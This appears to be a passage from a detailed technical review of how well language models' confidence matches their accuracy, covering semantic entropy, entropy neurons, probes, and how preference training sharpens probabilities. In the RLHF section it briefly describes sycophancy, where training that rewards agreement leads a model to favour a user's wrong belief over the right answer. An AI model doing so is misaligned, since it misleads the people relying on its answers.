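The same model, scored with the same per-token average, had an ECE of 3.8% on TriviaQA and 25.0% on HotpotQA. Most of the error was overconfidence. Accuracy was 73.8% on TriviaQA and 29.8% on HotpotQA. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so it was between 70.0% and 77.6% on TriviaQA and at most 54.8% on HotpotQA. If it was close to that upper limit, it fell by only 15 to 23 points on the harder questions, while accuracy fell by 44.

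The per-token average isn't the probability of any event, so there is no strong reason to expect it to be calibrated. On Natural Questions, its ECE was 11.7% with two worked examples in the prompt, 24.4% with eight and 13.4% with 64, even though accuracy rose steadily. Exact matching also makes the model look somewhat more overconfident, because it marks a right answer as wrong if it is worded differently.

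The share of samples has its own upward bias as a measure of confidence. Si and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution. If a model gives two one-token answers 60% and 40%, the first will make up about 64% of the samples. Choosing the most frequent answer also raises the measured confidence, because it favours answers that came up more often by chance. When two answers are equally likely, the more frequent one in ten samples has an average share of 62%.

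Both scores were better at ranking answers. On Natural Questions, the 10% of answers with the highest per-token average were right 83.1% of the time, and the 10% with the highest share of samples were right 77.0% of the time. On HotpotQA, where the per-token average was worst calibrated, the top 10% by that score were right 68.1% of the time, more than twice the overall rate.

### Entropy over strings and over meanings

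In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues tested only whether similar signals separate questions a model can answer from those it can't. One signal was the average loss per token on the model's most probable answer. They decided against the total loss because harder programming problems need longer programs, so the total would partly measure length.

Another was the entropy of the model's answers. They reasoned that a model will keep giving the same answer to a question it can answer, and will produce a variety of answers to one it can't. They sampled 200 answers *A* to each question *Q* at a temperature of 1 and averaged the negative log probability of the whole answer:

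$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[-\log P(A \mid Q)\bigr]$$

On trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model had lower average entropy on questions it got right than on those it got wrong. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems graded by running tests on the code, low entropy also went with more correct programs. But as the models grew, entropy became worse at separating correct programs from incorrect ones, as measured by AUROC. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote several different programs that all worked. For example, one program might reverse a list with a loop and another with a built-in function, and the two count as different answers in string entropy. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that string entropy isn't a robust measure of whether a model knows the answer, especially for larger models.

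The natural correction is to group answers by meaning before measuring the entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues credit the idea of grouping to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), and trace the popularity of the resulting measure, semantic entropy, to a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues. The 2024 method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *p(c)* is the share of samples in group *c*, semantic entropy is

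$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

Suppose someone asks a model five times which planet in the solar system has the shortest day:

| Sampled answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Jupiter | Jupiter |
| It's Jupiter. | Jupiter |
| The planet Jupiter | Jupiter |
| Jupiter has the shortest day. | Jupiter |
| Saturn | Saturn |

All five strings are different, so counting strings gives an entropy of log 5, or 1.61, the highest possible for five samples. Grouping them by meaning leaves two meanings with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and a semantic entropy of 0.50. If the model had named five different planets, both entropies would be 1.61, so only the semantic entropy differs between the two cases.

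Semantic entropy can rank questions by uncertainty, and AUROC can test that ranking. Calibration requires a probability, and the share of samples in the largest group provides one. In the example, this gives the model a confidence of 0.8 in Jupiter. Neither measure detects an error that the model makes every time, since five samples of the same misconception have a semantic entropy of zero and a confidence of 1.

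### When base models are calibrated over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues define the model's probability for a meaning *k* as the total probability of all the strings *z* that express it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

The function *B* assigns each answer a meaning. There are too many possible strings to add up all their probabilities, so the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used the share of the most common meaning as the confidence. For trivia, another language model shortened each answer and judged which answers were equivalent, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" would count as one. Choosing the most common meaning biases the confidence upward, though less with 50 samples than with ten. With 50 samples, two equally likely meanings would give an average confidence of 56% instead of 50%.

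Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on two trivia datasets, one of them chosen to be hard, and two sets of math problems. Each prompt included five worked examples. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and their calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on lettered questions.

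Their explanation extends the argument that training removes any miscalibration a model could easily correct. But the model outputs one token at a time, so it can lower the probability of a meaning only by changing the probabilities of tokens that may lead to it.

Suppose a model's answer about the capital of Australia can begin in three ways. It has to reduce its total probability for Canberra from 0.70 to 0.60:

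| First token | Probability | Chance of then answering Canberra | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 100% | 0.343 |
| The | 0.50 | 60% | 0.524 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0% | 0.133 |

The correction multiplies the probability of every string that means Canberra by the same factor *w*, here 0.643, and rescales the total to 1. If *g(a)* is the chance that an answer beginning with token *a* will mean Canberra, and *g*₀ is the chance before any token, the corrected probability of *a* is

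$$p'(a) = p(a)\,\frac{w\,g(a) + 1 - g(a)}{w\,g_0 + 1 - g_0}$$

So "The" becomes slightly more probable, even though most answers that begin with it mean Canberra. The right change depends on *g(a)*, so the network can make it only if it can already estimate how likely its own answer is to end in each way. It doesn't need to know the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the correction if it had these probabilities, but they assume that training finds it.

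The explanation predicts poor calibration when a model cannot foresee its answer, such as when it works through a math problem step by step before answering. Base models were well calibrated on both sets of problems when they answered immediately, but poorly calibrated and underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 make scattered mistakes, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 0.60. On the easier set, the most common answer was almost always right. Part of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from scoring the most common of 50 answers, since a single attempt in this example would be right 60% of the time.

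In a more direct test, five base models from the Qwen2.5 family were given a small set of additional weights, which were trained to produce the model's final answers straight from the question. Where the weights learned to match the distribution of answers closely, the original model was also well calibrated. The 15 results add limited evidence beyond the comparison of answer styles, because they come from one model family and one dataset, and most of the poor matches were cases with written reasoning. The smallest model is a more informative exception, since it was bad at predicting its own full-sentence answers and also poorly calibrated on them.

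Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if models were miscalibrated on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, because the argument only covers questions that resemble the training text.

### Rewording the statement of a fact

The wording around an answer can also change its probability. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) studied this in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* with 7,731 facts, such as where a person died. For each fact, they put the right answer and several wrong ones into the same sentence, for example "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They calculated the model's probability for each sentence and divided it by the total for all the candidate sentences. They repeated this with four other wordings of the sentence.

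They tested ten decoder models and six encoder models, none with more than 7 billion parameters. Their calibration error uses 20 bins with equal numbers of answers. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Type | One wording | Five wordings, majority answer | Five wordings, least confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7 billion | Decoder | 7.7 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | Decoder | 15.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
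| GPT-2, largest | Decoder | 24.0 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, smallest | Decoder | 29.5 | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa, large | Encoder | 44.1 | 22.8 | 14.4 |
| BERT, base | Encoder | 45.4 | 29.8 | 21.8 |

With a single wording, most of the models were heavily overconfident, and the larger decoder models were better calibrated. In both methods that use five wordings, Kissling and colleagues add the confidences from the wordings that produced the selected answer and divide by five. A wording that produced a different answer adds nothing, so disagreement lowers the confidence.

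The last column has the lowest errors in the table, but it oddly selects the answer given with the lowest confidence. Suppose four wordings favour Afghanistan, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70, and one favours Iran with 0.50. The majority answer is Afghanistan, with a confidence of 3.2 / 5, or 0.64. The last column selects Iran, with a confidence of 0.50 / 5, or 0.10. Afghanistan is correct, yet the squared error is 0.01 for Iran and 0.13 for Afghanistan. Some of the last column's advantage may therefore come from selecting answers that are easy to doubt. The majority column is the fairer test of rewording, though it has a smaller flaw, since Kissling and colleagues count a failed vote as having no calibration error.

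Agreement between wordings was a poor measure of confidence when used without the probabilities. All ten decoder models had a worse Brier score when confidence was the share of wordings that gave the majority answer than when it came from a single wording. A model can repeat the same mistake in all five wordings, and counting votes then gives the wrong answer a confidence of 1.

With one wording, every encoder model had a larger calibration error than the worst decoder model, OPT with 125 million parameters, whose error was 29.9%. The encoders were all fairly small, but so was that decoder. The two types also need different scoring. Multiplying a decoder's token probabilities gives the probability of the sentence. An encoder predicts each hidden token from the words on both sides of it, so multiplying its token probabilities gives a score that only resembles a sentence probability. The encoders'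 overconfidence may come from this scoring as well as from how they learn.

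## Where in the network is the confidence set?

Rewording an answer changes the confidence read from a model's output. Other researchers have looked inside the network for the components that produce this confidence. In the last layers of several models, they found neurons that sharpen or flatten the output distribution but hardly affect which token ranks first.

### The last steps of the computation

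A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, and every layer adds its output to it. A layer consists of attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of output weights by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

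After the last layer, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, σ. The unembedding matrix, which has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, turns the result into logits:

$$z = W_U\,\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)}$$

This leaves out LayerNorm's own learned weights, which researchers usually merge into the matrix. Llama models use a variant that skips the subtraction.

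Because of the division, doubling every entry of the residual stream has no effect on the logits. An entry that the unembedding matrix ignores can still affect them, because it counts towards σ. Suppose two networks with five entries choose between three cities. In both, the matrix multiplies each of the first three entries by 0.707 to get one city's logit, and gives the last two entries a weight of zero:

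| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 2, 0, −2, 1, −1 | 2, 0, −2, 4, −4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Logits | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Canberra | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Sydney | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Melbourne | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The two networks have the same values in every entry that the matrix uses, so they rank the cities in the same order. The second network has larger values in the two entries that the matrix ignores, which doubles the standard deviation and halves the logits. Its probabilities are the same as the first network's at a temperature of 2.

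A network can apply a different temperature to each token it predicts by writing to directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. Rescaling the whole matrix would give every prediction the same temperature.

### The discovery of entropy neurons

Training usually penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. For this reason, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined the neurons with the largest weights in a medium-sized GPT-2 model. One neuron in the last layer had the 15th largest weights, but its effect on the logits varied less across tokens than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this neuron seemed to have almost no effect on them.

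Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of one neuron, which they called an entropy neuron, at different values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons. Larger activations greatly increased the number that LayerNorm divides by. The entropy of the predictions rose, while the rank of the true next token stayed mostly the same. Another neuron, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy.

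Forcing an activation shows what a neuron can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues make this point, and they report cases where a higher activation lowered the entropy instead.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that each adjust the probability of one kind of token, such as years. Many neurons in the second half of the network raise the logits for tokens of a given kind, and many at the very end lower them. The suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token is of that kind. They suggest that the opposing neurons combine to give a better-calibrated estimate of whether, say, a year comes next. Confidence may therefore depend on many specialised neurons as well as a few general ones.

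### How entropy neurons work

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in GPT-2 Small. They selected six neurons with large weights and nearly uniform effects on the logits.

They first looked for directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the 768-dimensional residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the matrix scales each one. These values drop almost to zero around the 755th direction. The last dozen or so directions therefore correspond to the ignored entries in the five-entry example, and the six entropy neurons write almost only to them.

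The researchers then tested whether the neurons act through LayerNorm. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value, a step known as mean ablation, and measured the absolute change in the loss on each token. This is the neuron's total effect. They repeated the ablation while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share that passes through the divisor is

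$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 with the divisor held fixed, then 80% of its effect comes through the divisor. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total effect and the direct effect (measured with the divisor fixed) were nearly the same for 100 random neurons. They differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

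Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in all seven models they analysed: GPT-2 Small and Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the top token. Rescaling through the divisor accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect on the loss in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma.

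Differences in training may explain some of this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's values to zero during training. The version trained with dropout had a more pronounced set of ignored directions. They suspect that this encourages entropy neurons to form, but they did not test it.

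### What the neurons respond to

Reducing confidence lowers the average loss only where a model is overconfident. Suppose a model gives its top token 99% and the only alternative 1%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changes these to 95.5% and 4.5%. The loss rises by 0.04 if the top token is right and falls by 1.50 if it is wrong, so the change lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong more than about 2.3% of the time.

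Stolfo and colleagues observed this trade-off in neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. They capped the neuron's activation at its average and compared the model's losses with and without the cap. The neuron's activity slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented very high losses on confident mistakes. In one passage, GPT-2 wrongly predicted with high confidence that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity lowered that confidence.

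Neuron 2378 is especially active in repeated text. When a passage recurs, attention heads known as induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it, so the model becomes very confident. In tests on repeated 100-token passages, capping the neuron's activation during the repetition lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The reduction was at most 20% in natural text with a repeated six-token phrase.

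They also traced part of the neuron's input. Its average activation during the repetition was about 9, but it fell to about 4 when they disabled one induction head by making it attend only to the first token of the text. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated passages, the activation stayed at about 8. That average contains no information about which token the head is copying, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that text is being repeated.

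This is good evidence that the network has dedicated machinery for controlling how sharp its predictions are, largely separately from which token it favors. It is much weaker evidence that this machinery represents the model's own reliability. If the earlier layers tend to be overconfident in repeated passages, training can reduce the loss by connecting an entropy neuron to a signal that the text is repeating, even if no part of the network estimates how likely the prediction is to be right.

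Another neuron, 2870, comes closer to tracking reliability. It fires strongly only at the start of a repetition, when copying is most likely to be wrong. After "Mr. Smith" has appeared once, for example, a second "Mr." might introduce someone else. But the neuron could simply be responding to how long the repetition has lasted.

Stolfo and colleagues measured entropy and loss on running text, not the calibration of answers to questions, and they describe entropy as a rough proxy for confidence. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty when a model answers from retrieved documents, adds that Stolfo and colleagues tested the link with induction heads only on exact repetitions. This leaves open whether the link holds when a model must reconcile a document with what it learned in training.

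### Token frequency neurons

A high temperature moves all tokens towards equal probability. This is a poor prediction when a model has no information about the next token, because "the" is far more common than "zygote". The best prediction in that case would be the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters moves towards these frequencies as its entropy rises.

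They looked for neurons that control this movement. If *f* is a token's overall frequency, adding *c* log *f* to its logit, and doing the same for every other token, changes the probabilities to

$$p'_i \propto p_i\, f_i^{\,c}$$

A positive *c* favours common tokens. Unlike a temperature, this adjustment can change which token ranks first. Suppose "Sydney" is eight times as common in text as "Canberra". With *c* = 0.5, the ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's in the first network falls from 2.72 to 0.96, so Sydney ranks first.

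The researchers identified what they call token frequency neurons by ablating each last-layer neuron twice, once normally and once while holding the logits fixed along the direction of log token frequency. A neuron qualifies if its effect depends heavily on this direction. In GPT-2 Small and a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest token frequency neurons. In GPT-2 Small, however, the entropy neurons changed the distance between the output and the overall token frequencies much more than the token frequency neurons did.

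When the activation of one of these neurons in the smaller Pythia model rises, the output moves closer to the overall token frequencies and becomes less confident, even though the neuron's weights lower the logits of common tokens and raise those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so making them less probable moves the output towards the true frequencies. In repeated passages the same neuron had the opposite effect on confidence, since capping its activation raised the entropy. A high activation therefore doesn't always mean that the model is uncertain.

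### How much depends on these neurons

A model can work without entropy neurons with only a small increase in average loss. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's varying divisor with a fixed number throughout four sizes of GPT-2. They removed one normalisation step at a time and briefly trained the model after each removal to let it adapt. With a fixed divisor, a neuron can no longer flatten the distribution by lengthening the residual stream, and the researchers confirmed that the entropy neurons had become inactive.

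On filtered text, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. Either the neurons contributed little to average performance, or other components took over their function during the extra training.

On unfiltered text, the largest of these models had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original GPT-2. The median losses were similar, at 1.09 and 1.01. A very small number of sequences caused the increase in the average, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to extreme overconfidence on those sequences. The filter had removed text with tokens, such as control characters, that were missing from the data used for the extra training. Without a varying divisor, unusual inputs can produce very large logits, so the failure might have occurred even if the original model had no entropy neurons.

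*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) adds evidence for the mechanism. Instead of examining individual neurons, it used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the residual stream into many components. Some components in the ignored directions shifted the output's entropy far more than random components did, and a further test suggested that they acted through the normalisation step. Other components in those directions had almost no effect on entropy.

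Entropy neurons do not account for every difference in confidence between models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Llama and Mistral families with assistants built from them, and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, even though their confidence differed.

### Calibration from layer to layer

The last layer's neurons adjust a prediction that earlier layers have begun to form. The logit lens shows this intermediate prediction by applying the final LayerNorm and unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer.

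Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) at different layers on lettered MMLU questions. In Phi-2, whose last layer is number 31, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28 as the model became overconfident, then fell through the final layers while accuracy barely changed. Two Llama models and Mistral 7B showed similar trends. The pattern was clearest on tests of knowledge, because accuracy rose gradually on reasoning tests, which made it hard to separate changes in calibration from changes in accuracy.

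Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase, but their measurements can be explained more simply. Training optimises the output of the last layer, so the intermediate probabilities are an artefact of the logit lens and need not be calibrated. Lowering the confidence of every answer would reduce the ECE of an overconfident layer, even if the later layers could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

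An experiment in the same paper shows how much a uniform change can improve calibration. The researchers averaged the directions in which the last three layers moved the residual stream, then added a small amount of this average to the stream. This lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. Because they added the same vector for every question, the improvement can't have depended on information in that vector about which answers were wrong. The direction found in Phi-2 did not work in Llama 2 or Mistral.

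Joshi and colleagues also tested the directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks almost to zero. Removing the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of the matrix's singular values changed calibration only slightly and inconsistently, and they conclude that these directions play a limited part in calibration. But the test leaves the entropy neurons' main mechanism intact. LayerNorm calculates its divisor before the matrix is applied, so anything written to those directions still increases the norm of the residual stream and flattens the distribution. In the five-entry example, the last two entries halve the logits even though the matrix already gives them a weight of zero. A better test would hold the divisor fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did.

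*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) reports that the probability of the final answer develops across the layers in largely the same way for certain and uncertain outputs. It followed this probability through five models on 12 datasets, averaging separately over questions the models got right and wrong. It used the Tuned Lens, a variant of the logit lens that adds a trained correction for each layer. If uncertain predictions went through a separate process, their probabilities might develop differently, and the averages show no sign of this, though they can hide differences between individual questions.

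### What probes find in the hidden states

The residual stream may contain information about uncertainty that never reaches the output probabilities. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal vectors (its hidden states) as input and leaves the network unchanged.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used probes to separate two sources of uncertainty. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, so even a perfect model would be unsure which comes next. The output distribution can be equally spread out in both cases.

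Nobody knows the true distribution of the next token in ordinary text, so the researchers used a much larger model's predictions instead. They collected tokens on which LLaMA 7B was uncertain. If LLaMA 65B was almost certain about the same token, they attributed the smaller model's uncertainty to a lack of knowledge. If the larger model was also uncertain, they treated the token as inherently unpredictable, although the larger model might simply have lacked the knowledge too.

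The probes had to predict these labels from the smaller model's hidden states alone. Since the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, a probe could do well just by recovering the smaller model's entropy. To prevent this, the researchers trained each probe only on tokens within a narrow range of that entropy. Linear probes reached an AUROC above 0.9. Those trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code.

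The hidden states therefore contain information about the source of uncertainty that the output's entropy doesn't contain. But a probe might succeed by detecting what kind of token comes next. Ahdritz and colleagues observe that the tokens that only the larger model predicted confidently tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms, so a probe that detected an upcoming date could often give the right label without measuring what the smaller model has learned. The results on code make it less likely that the probes relied entirely on patterns specific to Wikipedia.

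Their second method, which needs no probe, puts a possible next token into the prompt, repeats the original text and checks whether the model now predicts that token confidently. The researchers expected a model that lacks knowledge to copy the suggestion more readily than one facing a free choice of words. The method distinguished the two cases better than chance.

Other probes test for truth instead of uncertainty. Du and colleagues credit Azaria and Mitchell (2023) with identifying truth signals in models' activations. Du and colleagues gave models true and false statements, such as a city paired with the right or wrong country, and subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting direction separates true statements from false ones. But someone else wrote these statements, and a model that can classify them may still fail to detect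 errors in its own answers.

In a more direct test of a model's own answers, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on all 36 layers of a forecasting model to predict whether its final answer would be correct. Probes on layers 19 to 24 best separated correct from incorrect answers, and AUROC was already about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. At that point, the probe may be detecting that some kinds of question are harder than others, which an observer could also learn from the questions and the model's past results.

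Probes that took a learned weighted average of the hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones well but were persistently overconfident. Probes based on the covariance of the hidden states (how their entries vary together) made this distinction equally well and were far better calibrated. Both kinds had access to the same hidden states, so a probe's calibration partly reflects its design.

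## Does calibration survive the training that makes an assistant?

Most of the good results for token probabilities come from base models, but the assistants people use have also had post-training. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to earn higher predicted rewards. RLHF rewards answers that people like, whereas log loss rewards probabilities that match how often each answer occurs.

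### First measurements on assistants

In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested RLHF models trained from their own base models. The raw probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but dividing all the logits by 2.5 (a temperature of 2.5) largely fixed this on three different sets of questions. Since the same temperature worked for all three, RLHF seemed to have sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount on each. They also point to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. But they warn that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

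OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, using part of MMLU. ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI's charts pool all four options of each question. If the ECE also pools them, and if the model was consistently overconfident, 0.074 means that its confidence in the answers it chose exceeded its accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

The gap is smaller where a model gets nearly everything right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on US medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right 55% of the time.

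### How a reward sharpens probabilities

Suppose a model can't distinguish between the questions in some group, and answer A is right for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks A with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This is highest at *q* = 1, while log loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6. Maximising the reward alone would therefore make the model put all its probability on A, which is wrong 40% of the time.

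To prevent such a collapse, RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *p*₀ is the starting distribution, *r* the reward and λ the weight of the penalty, training maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The best distribution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

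where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting *p*\* into the objective shows why. The objective becomes λ log *Z* minus λ times the divergence of *p* from *p*\*, and that divergence is zero only when the two match.

Training therefore multiplies each starting probability by a reward term, which shifts probability toward whichever answer has the higher expected reward. That is often the answer to which the base model already gave the higher probability. The correction in Nakkiran and colleagues' argument has the same form, but its factor comes from log loss and removes miscalibration.

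In the example, the starting probabilities and the expected rewards are both 0.6 and 0.4. With λ = 0.33, the reward terms are 6.16 and 3.36, and the new probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Raising the starting probabilities to the power 2.5 has the same effect, since 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.279 and 0.101, which rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. This is the same as multiplying the logits by 2.5, so dividing the new logits by 2.5 restores 0.6 and 0.4.

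The match is less exact for other starting probabilities. With the same λ, and expected rewards again equal to the starting probabilities, the more likely of two answers changes as follows:

| Starting probability | After reward training | After dividing the logits by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.733 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.932 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

Adjusting a single temperature corrects most of the miscalibration in this simple case, which may be why it worked for Kadavath and colleagues. But real reward models predict what people prefer, and real training may not reach the optimum.

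Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to *Know When You're Wrong*, it causes similar overconfidence because its loss depends only on how far the model has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. No term in the loss ties either probability to a frequency.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one trained on example conversations with ordinary log loss (supervised fine-tuning), and one that was then also trained on preferences with DPO. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated, so learning from preferences harmed this model's calibration much more than learning to follow instructions did.

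### When one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling can't restore the ranking of answers if the reward has changed it. Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, but the user has said they believe the wrong one. If training favours agreement and triples the weight of the wrong answer, the probabilities become 0.33 and 0.67, and no temperature puts the right answer ahead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, among the ways RLHF can harm calibration.

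A single temperature can't correct uneven sharpening. If training raises probabilities to the power 2.5 on trivia but leaves arithmetic alone, a temperature of 2.5 will restore calibration on trivia but lower a well-calibrated 0.90 on arithmetic to 0.71. If training pushes every answer to 0.999, right or wrong, a temperature can lower the average confidence to match the accuracy, but it can't recover information about which answers are wrong.

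Errors in opposite directions can also hide behind a good average. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, fitted a predictor of whether answers from the model Qwen3-8B were right. On computer-security questions where the predictor gave 70–80%, its mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. The researchers then split these answers by the reasoning the model had written:

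| Written reasoning | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

These scores come from a fitted predictor, so they aren't raw token probabilities, but the same problem can arise with any confidence score. Temperature scaling would change confidence by nearly the same amount in both groups, although it should go down in one and up in the other.

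### Asking for the confidence in words

Because assistants' probabilities looked unreliable, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether the models could state a better-calibrated confidence when asked. They used five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and three sets of questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. Many of the models didn't expose their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated an answer's probability from its share of ten samples. They compared this with percentages the models stated, either for a single guess or for the best of four. These are the ECEs for two of the models:

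| Model | Questions | Share of samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1 | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1 | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

Across all five models, the stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 comparisons when the models gave one guess and in 14 of 15 when they gave four. None of the models had extra training in stating confidence. Tian and colleagues suggest that listing alternatives helps for the same reason it helps people, who become less overconfident when they consider other answers.

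The comparison is somewhat biased against the probabilities. The share of samples that give the most common answer tends to be too high, and the researchers sampled the Claude models with a setting that drops unlikely tokens, which raises it further. If all ten samples agree, the share is exactly 1, and temperature scaling cannot lower it. This may partly explain why temperature scaling only reduced GPT-3.5's error on TruthfulQA from 0.451 to 0.317.

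Better calibration didn't always mean better discrimination. On TriviaQA, the confidence Llama 2 stated for a single guess had less than half the ECE of confidence measured by how often it gave an answer across samples, but the stated confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Later results point the other way. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Xiong and colleagues that found stated confidence less accurate than confidence read from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six newer assistants about each of the four options in MMLU questions, and compared P(True) with a stated percentage. P(True) had the lower ECE in all six. For the larger Llama 3.1, the ECE was 0.113 for P(True) and 0.414 for the stated percentage.

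Much of the disagreement probably comes from which answers the models rated. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's best guess, while three quarters of the options in the newer test were wrong. A model that stated 95% for every option in that test would have an ECE of 0.70, and the larger Qwen3 assistant had an ECE of 0.68. So stated confidence was often better calibrated for the 2023 assistants' best guesses, but this doesn't extend to every answer a model is asked to rate.

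### Assistants in 2026

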